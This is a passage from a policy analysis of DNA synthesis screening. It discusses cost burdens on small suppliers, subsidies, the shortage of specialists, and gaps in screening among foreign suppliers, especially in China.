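Some screening costs are fixed, so a small company pays more per order. Suppose a qualified reviewer costs $150,000 a year. A supplier with 100,000 orders a year pays $1.50 per order, while one with 2,000 pays $75, which is more than the price of the cheapest genes. Large companies might therefore support strict rules partly to keep out new competitors. NTI says major American suppliers have endorsed a law that covers the whole US market.

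Hovde and colleagues are largely unconvinced by this worry. About four companies control much of the bulk market, and they can all afford to screen. Smaller companies tend to sell long or difficult sequences at higher prices, so screening is a small part of their costs. Many work closely with each customer and already know what the DNA is for, so a regulator could accept simpler records from them. A small supplier can also buy screening as a service instead of hiring its own reviewer.

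Subsidies would be safer than exempting small companies, since an exemption would leave some suppliers' orders unscreened. IFP counts about 200 suppliers of gene-length DNA worldwide. Giving each $50,000 a year to help pay for reviewers would cost about $10 million annually, less than 7 percent of what Coefficient Giving had committed to biosecurity in 2026 by September.

People may be harder to find than money. IFP estimates that fewer than 50 people worldwide work full-time on the security of DNA synthesis. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad and colleagues (2026) say that, as far as they can tell, none of them works full-time on benchtop synthesizers, even though the new US policy covers these machines.

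### Suppliers in other countries

National screening rules leave gaps abroad. According to IFP, 25 percent of the companies that sell gene-length DNA are in the United States, 11 percent in the EU and 33 percent in China. If every US and EU supplier screened and nobody else did, only 36 percent of suppliers would screen, well below the level at which IFP's model shows large benefits. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) add in *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* that many suppliers in poorer countries have no explicit duty to screen, often because their governments have not yet considered the issue.

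Rules for access to a large market can influence some of these suppliers. North America accounts for about 55 percent of the world market, which gives many foreign suppliers a reason to sell there. Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that American requirements could spread screening through trade without an international treaty. IFP describes a German supplier that began using a premium screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for US research grants.

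The effect in China has been weaker. According to Hovde and colleagues, only one Chinese company had declared by January 2026 that it followed the voluntary US framework, although some others belong to the industry consortium and say they screen. A law covering every sale to American customers would give Chinese suppliers a stronger reason to comply, but it could raise prices for American laboratories that buy cheap DNA from China.

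RAND Europe thinks strict rules are unlikely to send as many customers abroad as European suppliers may fear, because DNA is a small part of research budgets and major suppliers already face similar expectations elsewhere. In its model, an EU law is worth the cost even if no other country follows, and wider adoption would raise the net benefit by about half.

None of these rules affects a supplier that sells only in a country without a mandate. Donors could offer such suppliers free software and help pay their reviewers, which would remove most of the direct cost of screening. The suppliers could still lose customers to local competitors that don't screen, and only their own governments can prevent that.
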